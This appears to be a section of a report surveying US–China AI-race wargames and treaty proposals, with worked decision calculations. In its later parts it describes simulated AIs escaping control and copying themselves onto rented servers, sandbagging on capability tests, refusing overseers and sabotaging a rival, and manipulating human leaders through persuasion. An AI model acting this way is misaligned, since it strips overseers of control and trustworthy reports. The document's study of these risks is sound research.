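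The team holding the finished AI may be a company. When the American government and its technology companies work as partners, the companies often keep the final say over deployment, while the government supplies military protection. In China, the state and its companies tend to act almost as one team from the start, and the state often nationalises the companies late in the game. A refusal to wait may therefore show what players think an American company would do under competitive pressure, which is weaker evidence of what a president with the power to overrule that company would do.

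### Why an earlier pause went better

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observe that pausing AI development before anyone reached AGI or comprehensive AI services often led to better endings. This is consistent with the claim that no team delayed, because the two decisions come at different points in the game. In an early pause, players stop work on the next level of capability while nobody has a system to deploy. The facilitators' offer comes later, when a team has funded the research and is one decision away from winning.

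Teams give up less by pausing early, because none of them has an AI ready to deploy yet. They also have several rounds left to check that the AI is safe and that the other side has stopped. By the time a team can deploy, there may be no rounds left, so a team that waits might finish the game without a win. The two findings also come partly from different runs, since teams that pause early and stay paused may never reach the deployment choice. The teams that do reach it are disproportionately those that failed to cooperate earlier.

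This fits the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which restraint becomes harder as AGI approaches if the gains from winning outweigh the danger. The players at the top of the technology tree behaved as though the gains were greater. A facilitator's reminder that the system could be unsafe evidently didn't frighten them enough to hold back, though a more frightening late warning might.

The evidence that early pauses help is weaker than the evidence that late ones don't happen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many runs included an early pause, and they call such caution "perhaps less realistic". Players who agree on a pause are probably also more willing to fund safety research and less likely to attack each other, so the pause may partly reflect cooperation that already existed. Early restraint also faded in some runs, where governments took strong action on AI safety at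 first and then turned to other goals.

Almost every run had at least one team that championed safety, sometimes only from the middle of the game. The facilitators suspect that this partly reflects players' own convictions or a cynical bid for diplomatic influence. That team often helped steer the game towards safer deployment, but couldn't ensure a good ending without the other teams' cooperation.

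### Agreements and the secret check

Players who portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically were more likely to open negotiations near the end of the game. By then they had little time, and they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. When they did hurriedly draft an agreement, a team often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict within minutes.

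Under an optional rule, the facilitator secretly asks each party to a treaty whether it will comply or defect. Verification makes cheating harder, but usually at least one party chooses to defect. It tends to be a team with a lot of AI researchers, which gains more than a weak team from a few extra months of secret work.

In the previous section's worked example, at a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state that honours a joint pause expects 60, and one that races while its rival pauses expects 80. If the rival finds out in time and resumes racing, the cheating state expects only 35. Cheating is therefore worse than honouring the pause once the chance of getting caught in time exceeds 20/45, or about 44%. This suggests that verification could deter cheating even if it were far from perfect, which is encouraging for treaty designers.

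But the calculation depends on the rival having time to respond. In the final round of a game, a team that discovers the cheating can do little except attack, so even a high chance of detection may not deter anyone. Real governments would not know which round was the last, but they might still act as if they were in it if they believed that the first state to deploy radically transformative AI would decide the contest permanently.

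Verification also takes up actions that a team could use for other goals. Players rarely prioritized audits of AI developers, although deception was common in most runs. A government has two actions a round, so if it builds an inspection regime, it has to forgo something else, such as attracting researchers or defending itself against hackers. The benefits of inspections come later, and the rival shares them because it also gains assurance.

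The rules let teams act in secret, which makes cheating easy. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the frontier of AI until all the safety research is complete, then secretly continues to advance it. Teams also publicly denounced others for the kind of thing they were doing in private. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did, so a president could sign an agreement in good faith and still be unable to keep it. Verification between two states is not enough if either government can't see what its own companies are doing.

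Players found it easier to coordinate when governments took control of their companies, either by nationalising them or by forming partnerships. Nationalisation combined with an international agreement gave the best chances of a good ending. Few runs had both, and even then deception could make the agreement collapse and lead to conflict. The facilitators say the best prospects come from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and signing treaties with rigorous verification. Even when nobody successfully violates an agreement, the facilitator typically still rolls dice to determine whether the AI is safe, because a treaty gives researchers time to make a system safe but doesn't guarantee that they will.

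### What an American election can undo

The American team faces an election every two rounds, or four years of game time. The facilitator rolls dice for the result and takes account of the economy, civil unrest and foreign interference. In the round before a vote, the team sometimes uses all its actions to improve its party's chances, leaving none for negotiating with China.

When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new administration often broke with the previous strategy in the next round. Other states could no longer count on existing agreements, and these runs tended to end badly. The damage depended on how the players chose to portray the new president, and even American players had trouble switching quickly from playing one party's president to playing the other's. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher said that race conditions in the game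 were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that the same thing was happening in reality.

The finding about particular parties depends heavily on the players' politics, but the difficulty of relying on an American promise does not. A ten-year pause would span at least two presidential elections, so each state has to judge both whether the current American government means its promise and whether the next one will keep it. Players saw China as more consistent and at least as diligent about safety, though most players came from Europe or North America and were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones.

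### When a warning provokes an attack

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in quite a few runs of Intelligence Rising, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from achieving radically transformative AI. This weakens the hope that a shared danger will restrain rivals, because that hope assumes a frightened government will want to stop its own AI and negotiate over the other side's.

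One reason a rival government may use military force is fear that the leader's AI is unsafe. This tends to happen when two American companies neglect safety as they race each other, and China takes the risk more seriously than they do. China believes the warning but cannot switch off an American company's AI. If it also has no agreement to invoke and does not trust Washington to intervene, bombing the data centres may look like the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

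The other motive is fear of domination by a rival, which has nothing to do with misalignment. Without a treaty that protects its independence, a state may expect a rival with radically transformative AI to dominate it permanently, even if that AI does exactly what its makers want. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety efforts come to nothing because a state that was behind started a conflict to prevent the leader from locking in its power and values. Better safety research may do nothing to reduce this fear, since an AI that reliably obeys Washington would still threaten Beijing.

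It can be hard to tell whether players attack a rival's AI project because they fear the technology or because they want it. In one example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close to radically transformative AI and launch a joint cyber operation that would either halt the project or put them in a position to steal the technology. A government willing to use the stolen system is not acting mainly out of fear that it is uncontrollable. Theft can also restart the race at a dangerous point. Late in the game, surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI research and the other in cyber strength, so a successful hack in the last round erased the research lead. Some runs then moved to negotiations and others to escalation, while in others nobody reacted and both blocs deployed their systems.

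Like diplomacy, war failed to pause AI development. In around a third of the more recent runs, China moved against Taiwan mainly because of competition for computing power, and used force to seize the island's advanced chip factories. This set Western companies back considerably, but disruption to chip supplies generally slowed AI progress without stopping it. Players used nuclear weapons in a few runs. Military conflict never improved the ending and generally made safe deployment less likely, because it destroyed data centres and safety research, killed researchers and gave the survivors a reason to rush.

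Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the game made them much more worried about a direct war over AI. The possibility of such a war makes it riskier than it looks for a government to disclose that its own AI is misaligned. Telling a rival may win its cooperation, but it also reveals that a dangerous and possibly powerful system exists, where it is and who is failing to control it. Disclosure is safer if the same message shows that the government has already stopped work on the system.

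### Guarantees for whoever comes second

The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Each side would promise that, if it developed radically transformative AI first, the other could keep its own system of government. The facilitators describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but they grew more accepting of a Chinese victory in the race, especially under such a guarantee, and would prefer it to a global catastrophe.

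In the deployment calculation above, a guarantee reduces d, which is how much worse a rival's victory is than no victory at all. With L at 4, lowering d from 2 to 0 raises the standard of safety a team should demand from 40% to 80%. A guarantee also weakens the case for a last-minute attack. A guarantee could therefore make players more cautious without any new evidence about the AI.

The promise is hard to make credible because the winner has the least reason to keep it once it has won. If China promised to let Western states build their own AI after it won, for example, it is unclear who could then make it comply. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest building the constraint into the AI systems, with outside oversight to confirm that developers have done so. This would require unprecedented cooperation between rivals on their most sensitive national security technology. States willing to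 allow that much access might already be able to agree on a pause.

The guarantee would also leave some disputes unresolved. China claims Taiwan, so it would not accept a definition of autonomy that protected the island's government. It is also unclear how much independence a state keeps if it must rely on a rival's AI. A Western country might find that a Chinese system followed the Chinese government's principles on censorship and monitoring citizens, and China would have similar worries about an American system.

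Sharing safety research requires less trust than agreeing to slow down. Teams usually reached the end of the game with very different levels of safety knowledge. Some had kept their research private for fear of revealing capabilities, others had ignored what was public, and others had no time to adapt methods designed for a different system. Since one unsafe AI can ruin the ending for everyone, a leader gains from helping a careless rival even if the rival contributes nothing. The facilitators accept that some teams will take advantage of this, but think others should still fund the research.

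Some safety methods make an AI more useful as well as more controllable, so not all of them can be shared safely. Sharing also works better as part of a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified halt between the United States and China. In the model, matched safety research raises the value of cooperating and reduces the temptation to break out, because both countries make progress on safety while neither advances its capabilities. In Intelligence Rising, a team that shares its safety work while the race continues may just help its rival deploy sooner.

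### A treaty drafted in advance

Players who began negotiating in the last half-hour had to invent an inspection regime while racing. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has tried to write one in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

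The agreement would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a new model, measured in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover training runs smaller than those behind some models already in public use. Existing models could stay in service. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, to stop developers from making up for the missing computation with more efficient methods.

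To check compliance, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report each chip's use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites using supply records and electricity use, with help from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, and each could make its own checks.

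This proposal addresses the secret research that undermined treaties in the game. A company could not easily sign a ban and carry on in private if inspectors were in its data centres and its government knew where its chips were. Scher and colleagues also want to stop development before AI can automate AI research, so the limits would apply long before anyone had to decide whether to deploy. Players sometimes accepted this earlier kind of pause, and a draft treaty ready to sign would save time that they did not have.

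A halt addresses the fear of domination only while it lasts. If nobody builds superintelligence, nobody can use it to subjugate a rival, so a state that is behind has less reason to attack. The fear returns when the halt ends or seems about to collapse. It would be greater if algorithms had improved in secret, because a state that broke the agreement could train a far more capable model on the same chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* also discusses the limited life of such arrangements, and finds that cheaper monitoring and a faster response to violations can make cooperation last longer.

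An American election could also end the agreement, and inspectors could not prevent that. Scher and colleagues envisage a halt that might last for decades, through many changes of government. They acknowledge that it would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry. A candidate could cite any of these as a reason to leave the agreement. The halt would also need to include other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two powers without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Intelligence Rising offers little evidence on this, because its main teams come from only two countries.

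The largest gap is the political will for a treaty, which Scher and colleagues say does not yet exist. The players who passed over audits had the same problem on a smaller scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical story in which the will does appear. After an AI breaks out of its developer's security and copies itself onto rented servers, the United States and China, each by then running a national AI project, agree to restrict new training runs. In Intelligence Rising, the AI usually escapes after the teams have made their last decision, when there is no one left to negotiate with.

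## Do officials turn to China after a rogue AI attack?

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise starts roughly where a game of Intelligence Rising that goes badly ends, with AI agents already loose. Players have to advise the President on a dangerous system that has already killed people, rather than choose whether to deploy one, and decide whether China is a suspect or a partner. In all four runs, players said that cooperation with China would be vital once they knew an AI was to blame. They also said that the attack would be an act of war if China turned out to be the attacker.

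### Who played

Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All 11 players in the fourth run were current or former officials, while the other three runs had only six officials among 39. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND invited serving officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries.

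The players formed a Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council. RAND asked them to represent the interests of their assigned posts without imitating anyone who had held them. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, with little change in politics or technology. Players discussed courses of action that RAND had written as if they came from the players' staffs. RAND made small changes to the scenario and these options between the four runs to sharpen the discussion.

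### An attack by persons unknown

In the first turn, with 26 people dead in Los Angeles and no known culprit, the players had to say whom they suspected, how the United States should respond and how it could prevent another attack.

Every group discussed who was most likely behind the attack, and the response they wanted depended on the answer. If it was China, players wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, players might need a broad international coalition, preferably one that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

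The players saw these courses as mutually exclusive, because a government can't easily rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for deep collaboration on network security. The committee couldn't partly pursue both while waiting to learn who was guilty, so attribution (establishing who or what caused the attack) mattered greatly to the players. In every run, several wanted the government to invest in analysing and attributing AI-enabled attacks quickly.

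A government might prepare for war with a country it thinks is probably innocent if it considers being unprepared more harmful than mobilising by mistake. Let p be the probability that China carried out the attack. Mobilising against an innocent China does harm W, because it loses China's help against the AI and could start a war. Seeking cooperation with a guilty China does harm T, because it leaves the United States unprepared for another attack. Mobilising does less expected harm when p × T > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently when p > W/(W + T). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 25% if being unprepared is three times as harmful as mobilising by mistake.

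Fear of a second strike raises T and so lowers the threshold. Players in all four runs worried about further attacks and said the uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. An ambiguous AI attack could therefore bring the two countries closer to war even if most officials suspected the AI.

American forces have reportedly already acted on a mistaken suspicion of China that involved AI, though not a rogue one. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an analyst wrongly identified its cargo as components for nuclear weapons. According to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and had used a large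 language model to generate the intelligence report.

Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Such measures give the government time to investigate before it blames anyone. But every group doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown, and players didn't know which systems were most at risk. Some of the machines may be imported, so a shutdown could need help from foreign manufacturers, presumably including Chinese ones.

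### When the culprit is an AI

In the second turn, players learn from the briefing that uncontrolled AI agents are to blame and have spread worldwide. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Players in all four runs now called for international cooperation, including with China. They thought diplomacy would be hard to organise in the time available, so they wanted a back channel to Beijing (a private line outside formal diplomacy) set up before any crisis. Officials on both sides could use it to learn about the danger beforehand and then to coordinate a response. The group made up entirely of officials reached this view, as did the groups dominated by analysts, so it doesn't seem to reflect only researchers' enthusiasm for dialogue. Smith and colleagues report discussions, not votes, so it is unclear how many of the 50 players agreed.

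The exercise also made turning to China easier than it would be in a real crisis. RAND had fixed the second turn in advance, so a committee that had advised mobilising against China would not have had to call a government that had just watched American forces mobilise for a week. Players also got a firm answer from the briefing about who the attacker was, although they still wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether their release was an accident. If the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory, it would be partly true to blame either a rogue AI or China, and the two responses that players thought incompatible would both have supporters.

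Players were strongly concerned that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter aggression while the United States was distracted. A country can deter another on one matter and work with it on a different one. But deterrence usually involves visible military preparations, which a nervous government in Beijing might mistake for the start of an attack.

Every group also wanted to strike back at the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy. If the agents had spread worldwide, some infected computers would presumably be in China. An American operation against them would be hard to distinguish from a cyberattack on China, so the United States might need to get China's consent, or at least warn it, before attacking the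 AI there.

One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A back channel over ordinary networks might then fail when officials needed it, and an AI might be able to read or fake the messages. The channel would need its own secure equipment, or people who knew each other well enough to meet in person and be believed.

Many players thought the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. If they were right, the willingness to cooperate came too late to do much good. Cooperation would have helped more before the agents escaped, when it would have meant limiting what each country built.

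### Whether the emergency slows AI development

Smith and colleagues report no recommendation that the United States pause AI development or ask China for a joint pause. Players wanted to shut down infected data centres, robots and vulnerable infrastructure. Some of these shutdowns might slow AI research for a while, but as a side effect.

In every run, at least some players responded to evidence that AI had escaped control by arguing that the United States would need AI-enabled defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. They wanted a plan for continuing AI research and development during an attack, so that the government could quickly build and deploy AI for cyberdefence.

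There are reasons to build AI defences after such an attack. Rogue agents would carry on even if their opponents stopped developing AI, and software that finds and repairs weaknesses faster than people can might be the only defence fast enough to work. It would not have to be the most powerful AI that anyone could build. But an AI that is good at finding weaknesses to repair is usually also good at finding weaknesses to exploit, and a rival can't easily tell which use its developers intend. If both countries rushed to build such defences, they could race harder than before, even while sharing information about infected networks.

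In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, an attack by a rogue AI should make restraint easier by raising both sides' estimate of c, the added danger from racing. But it may also make restraint harder by raising the value of having the stronger AI. The model doesn't determine which effect would be larger. The Robot Insurgency players discussed the need for defensive AI, but they didn't have to bargain with a rival over it.

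The absence of a pause is fairly weak evidence that players opposed one. Smith and colleagues set out to identify the judgments, capabilities and plans that a government would need in a crisis, and their notetakers concentrated on these. With people dying and factories under hostile control, a committee would naturally deal with the emergency first. Still, RAND asked in the first turn how to prevent future attacks, so players had a chance to propose limits on AI development. In two runs, players also considered what the country could have done before the crisis, and discussed building shutdown switches into networked products. They raised concerns about security and civil rights even about this measure, which would restrict how companies deploy AI in machines but would not stop anyone from training a more capable system.

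Robot Insurgency also isn't mainly about the fear of losing the AI race, which RAND explores in other scenarios. Its players had less reason to think about the race than players who hear that China is about to win it.

### When nobody can confirm the cause

The theory in section two predicted that an ambiguous attack would produce little restraint and that a clear briefing might produce more. In Robot Insurgency, participants showed little restraint after the ambiguous attack, and the clear briefing in the second turn was followed by improvement only in emergency cooperation. Real officials may never receive a briefing that clear.

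The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a more ambiguous simulation, which Mariami Tkeshelashvili and Jennifer Tang ran on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. It began with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Players then saw signs of foreign interference, followed by weaknesses in infrastructure and a report that China might have achieved AGI. Each addition gave them another explanation for the incident or another reason to fear China. An official who suspects that an AI has escaped may want to call China, but may hesitate if Chinese spies could have caused the incident and China could be about to overtake the United States.

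Some participants played China, and others played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. They argued over how to verify intelligence, how to contain the danger and what response would be proportionate. The organisers did not report whether the American and Chinese players cooperated, so the simulation is evidence of how confusing such a crisis would be, but not of how it would end. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". Later, in 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed five warning levels for loss of control. Level zero means nobody has seen any signs of it, level one covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and level two includes isolated incidents in systems already in use. Such a scale may help with verifying intelligence, because if both governments adopted it, they could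 at least argue about the same evidence.

A role-play from an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts suggests that the two sides would still have trouble believing each other. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes the role-play as recalled by an unnamed former senior US official. ("Track 2" means talks between people outside government, often with close ties to it.) The role-play involves two countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. A weapon belonging to one hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The first country then tries to prove that it did not intend the attack and that an algorithm had gone wrong.

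The participants quickly concluded that, given the tension between the United States and China, "nobody's going to believe either side" and each would assume the other had acted deliberately. The official thought this was a revelation for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles and now saw that they would need detailed standards for safety and transparency. This is one American's memory of an exercise about a military weapon, and it doesn't include the date or the number of players. The weapon also malfunctioned while under its owner's authority, whereas a rogue AI would be acting without anyone's authority.

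But the disbelief is reasonable, and the same reasoning would apply to a rogue AI. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China deliberately launched an attack and a 50% chance that a Chinese AI acted by itself. Beijing then says it was the AI. An innocent government would certainly say so, but a guilty one would too, perhaps nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the chance of guilt falls only from 50% to 47%. If officials mobilise at anything above 25%, as in the earlier calculation, they would still mobilise after the denial.

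If Beijing hands over computer logs and a copy of the AI, and a guilty government could fake these convincingly only one time in ten, the chance of guilt falls to about 9%, well below the threshold. So evidence that is hard to fake could turn a likely war into a joint response, while a sincere statement through a back channel might achieve almost nothing by itself. These figures are invented, but hard-to-fake evidence would be more persuasive than easily faked evidence with other figures too.

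Producing such evidence would be painful, because the logs and the AI might reveal secrets or weaknesses. The former official told DefenseScoop that neither country would likely let the other lead an investigation into an accident involving its own military. Participants in the dialogue were instead drafting standards for what each side should do after an incident, so that each could trust the other to find the cause and keep the system out of use until the problem was fixed. This restraint would cover only the system that failed.

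Different attitudes to risk and different definitions could make agreement harder. The same official said that at one meeting about acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested a 75% safety level, which shocked the Americans because it implied a 25% risk of an accident. The participant may have been joking. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part, said the two sides had misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing.

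### Whether China would answer the call

American players in the RAND runs were willing to ask Beijing for help. Nobody played China, so the runs provide no evidence about whether Beijing would give it.

China would have an obvious reason to help, since the agents in the scenario also threaten its networks. Some Chinese experts favour preparing for such an event. A commentary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for international cooperation when AI fails unexpectedly, and lists malfunctions of advanced systems among the risks the two countries could discuss. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a six-day visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control with Chinese researchers, officials and industry representatives, and concludes that there was a basis for structured dialogue. These contacts are unofficial,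 and people who attend such meetings are probably more open to cooperation than those who would manage a war scare.

A committee in Beijing would face the American committee's problem in reverse. Before opening Chinese networks to a joint operation, it would have to ask whether Washington had launched the attack or an American company had lost control of the agents. It might also want concessions. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An American team that listed "cooperate with China" as an option would need to know what it would offer in return, but the RAND exercise had no Chinese team to raise the question.

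Some researchers have since also called for a channel set up in advance, as the players wanted. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing forum modelled on the regular talks that the U.S. and Chinese militaries hold about safety at sea. The two countries would use it to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of AI incidents and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren argue that such forums survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. They published the proposal in September 2026, the same month Washington announced an incident channel with Beijing.

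Earlier dialogue has produced at least one agreement between leaders. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University found that they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024 (Brookings, 2025). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the survival of these talks to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". That is encouraging for a back channel, because the two sides can keep talking while they remain suspicious of each other. But the nuclear principle required neither country to reveal anything or give the other access to its computers, and the Robot Insurgency players would have needed both disclosure and access within days.

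## What happens when a participant plays the misaligned AI?

The AI in Robot Insurgency did only what RAND had scripted. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person plays the AI and can lie, bargain or set the other players against each other. Participants have described four runs in some detail. In one, an alarmed American government arranged a joint pause and the humans won. In another, an alarmed China couldn't get a deal from the United States, and the AIs won. In a run in Washington, governments shut AI down around the world after it openly turned on people, but the players concluded they had been too slow. A run in November 2024 ended well mainly because the AI had been given good values by a dice roll.

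Each account is one participant's recollection of a single run. Together they suggest that evidence of misalignment is of little use unless somebody notices it, the state leading the race believes it, and enough time remains to act.

### Where the game came from

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, founded the AI Futures Project, which released *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. At the story's turning point, according to a summary in 80,000 Hours' 2025 podcast interview with Kokotajlo, the safety team at a fictional American company finds evidence, but not proof, that its newest AI is working against the company. A committee of ten executives and officials must decide whether to freeze the AI, which would undo months of progress. The executives say that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is only two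 months behind. The story has two endings, and the exercise lets players look for others.

The exercise is older than the published story, *AI 2027*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz played a version at a conference in November 2024 and described it in *AI 92 behind the curve* (2024). *AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 exercises, according to a teaching guide to the story. The game and the story therefore share many assumptions, so any agreement between them on how a race would go is not independent confirmation.

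Nobody seems to have published a tally of how the runs ended, so we can't say what share led to cooperation. The organisers count more than 30 runs, but that total may leave some out, because the AI Futures Project invites other groups on its *About Us* page to run the exercise themselves. *AGI animals wargame* describes an adaptation that 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. Mowshowitz heard that the one earlier group with something like a national security background had a "rather hopeful" game, but he gives no details.

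The organisers have also revised the starting point. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised one session as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. Its scenario begins in January 2028, when an American company has built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Players represent the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn covers one to three months, and the facilitator, called "Reality", also plays the rest of the world.

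In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* (2025), the organisers say they want an online version that millions of people could eventually play, perhaps with language models in the other roles. That could supply far more runs to study, but AI models would play many of the governments.

### The person behind the AI

The AI player's goals can be aligned, misaligned or a mixture of the two. The AI becomes more capable over the rounds, including at training its own successors, but the person playing it does not. Adler assumed that a real superintelligence would have come up with better plans than his. The other players may therefore face an opponent that is too easy to beat late in the game, unless the facilitator's rulings compensate.

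One person may also have to play many AIs. In the run with an alarmed China, the AIs in OpenAI's data centres had almost identical instructions and worked together. They made up about 20% of all AIs at first and more than half at one point. The five largest AI factions had around 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so the game could treat the rest as minor. A reader of the account objected that real AIs would have thousands or millions of different goals, because each copy's goals would come largely from its instructions.

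A pause would be easier to enforce if a few AI factions in a few companies' data centres held nearly all the power, because two governments could in principle stop them. Stopping millions of independent AIs in public use would be much harder.

### Evidence that players miss or misread

In the run with an alarmed China, a dice roll determined that the AI would seek power within some ethical limits. American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for obvious misconduct. The participant who described the run thought that good tests for power-seeking and persuasion don't exist in the real world either, because realistic situations for observing them are hard to build.

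Suppose players think an AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and their test detects one in five misaligned AIs and never flags an aligned one. If the AI passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls only to 44%. The companies could still have cited that pass to anyone who asked them to stop, and China would have had no failed test to show Washington.

Players have made the opposite mistake too. In another run, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know it. Each time Western governments tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. Afterwards, the person playing the AI said it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

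A false alarm like this might cause a pause, but a government that later learned the truth would probably be slower to believe the next warning. A rival would also struggle to interpret the news, since Beijing could take an American announcement that "our AI is refusing to show us what it can do" as an excuse for hiding a breakthrough.

It can be unclear whether an AI is misaligned. In one run, the AI had good values but didn't trust the Trump administration, which had taken over the American company. It refused to help build more capable AI until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. Officials in Washington had reason to call it misaligned, because its developers had not intended the refusal. A Chinese official whose project it attacked would have had equally good reason to call it an American weapon. The two governments might have agreed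 on all the facts and still disagreed about whether the AI threatened them both.

An AI can also slow the race by itself. In one exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they largely refused to improve themselves rapidly because they doubted they could control the resulting superintelligences. Commentators pointed out that such AIs might face the same dilemma as governments, since an AI that refused could expect a competitor's AI to go ahead. The commentators disagreed about whether a slightly smarter AI would share this doubt or work out how to control its successor.

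### When the AI gives the advice

A player who has noticed the danger may still get advice about it from the AI. In the run with an alarmed China, every strategically important actor needed AI advisers once the systems became capable enough. The AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. The participant concluded that an AI could in effect take over the world by persuasion fairly early in the game, when it was very persuasive but not yet superhuman.

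Such an AI might even follow its instructions and accept correction. The AIs in this run partly aimed to follow OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. They put principles such as human rights first and their operators' instructions second. During a power struggle inside an American company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote those instructions. The participant also saw persuasion as a danger, because people influenced by an AI may rewrite its rules to match what it already wants.

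An AI that wanted to prevent a joint pause could cast doubt on whether China would pause, without having to convince the President that the AI itself was safe. In the worked example in section two, at a 30% risk of catastrophe, a state needs to be about 64% confident that its rival will pause before it will pause too. Lowering a president's confidence from 70% to 60% would be enough to keep the race going, and an AI adviser could do that with selective but accurate intelligence. An AI adviser in Beijing could do the same.

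It is very uncertain how much of this would happen in reality. The participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. Mowshowitz found that assumptions about when abilities such as superhuman persuasion arrive strongly affected how his game went. The organisers and the facilitator choose those assumptions, so a run in which an AI gains power through persuasion shows what would follow if AIs were that persuasive, but is not evidence that they will be.

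Mowshowitz also thought that AIs might not need to manipulate anyone to gain power. Playing the head of OpenAI, he found the pull towards trusting the AIs stronger than he had realised. He thought people would delegate to an AI that seemed helpful and aligned because they would expect their competitors to do so if they did not, and that only a collective agreement could prevent this.

### Why it matters who is alarmed

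The most useful comparison is between two runs, one with a US-led attempt at a pause and one with a China-led attempt. One participant played in both, and withheld the other players' names under a confidentiality rule. In each run, the government leading the attempt was more alarmed and more competent than this participant expected it to be in reality. In the US-led run, the American government set out to lead an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the China-led run, the Chinese government regarded both an AI catastrophe and American dominance as unacceptable. The other human players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to act.

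The humans won the US-led run easily because they paused. In the China-led run, the AIs won easily. China could be ahead in safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, but it had nothing to offer that would persuade the United States and its leading company to stop, because neither cared about the risk of an AI takeover.

The participant explained the difference by what each side would get if talks failed, which negotiators call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Without a deal, the United States would probably win the race and China would probably lose it, with both facing the same risk of an AI takeover. China therefore had reason to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they feared opposing the United States.

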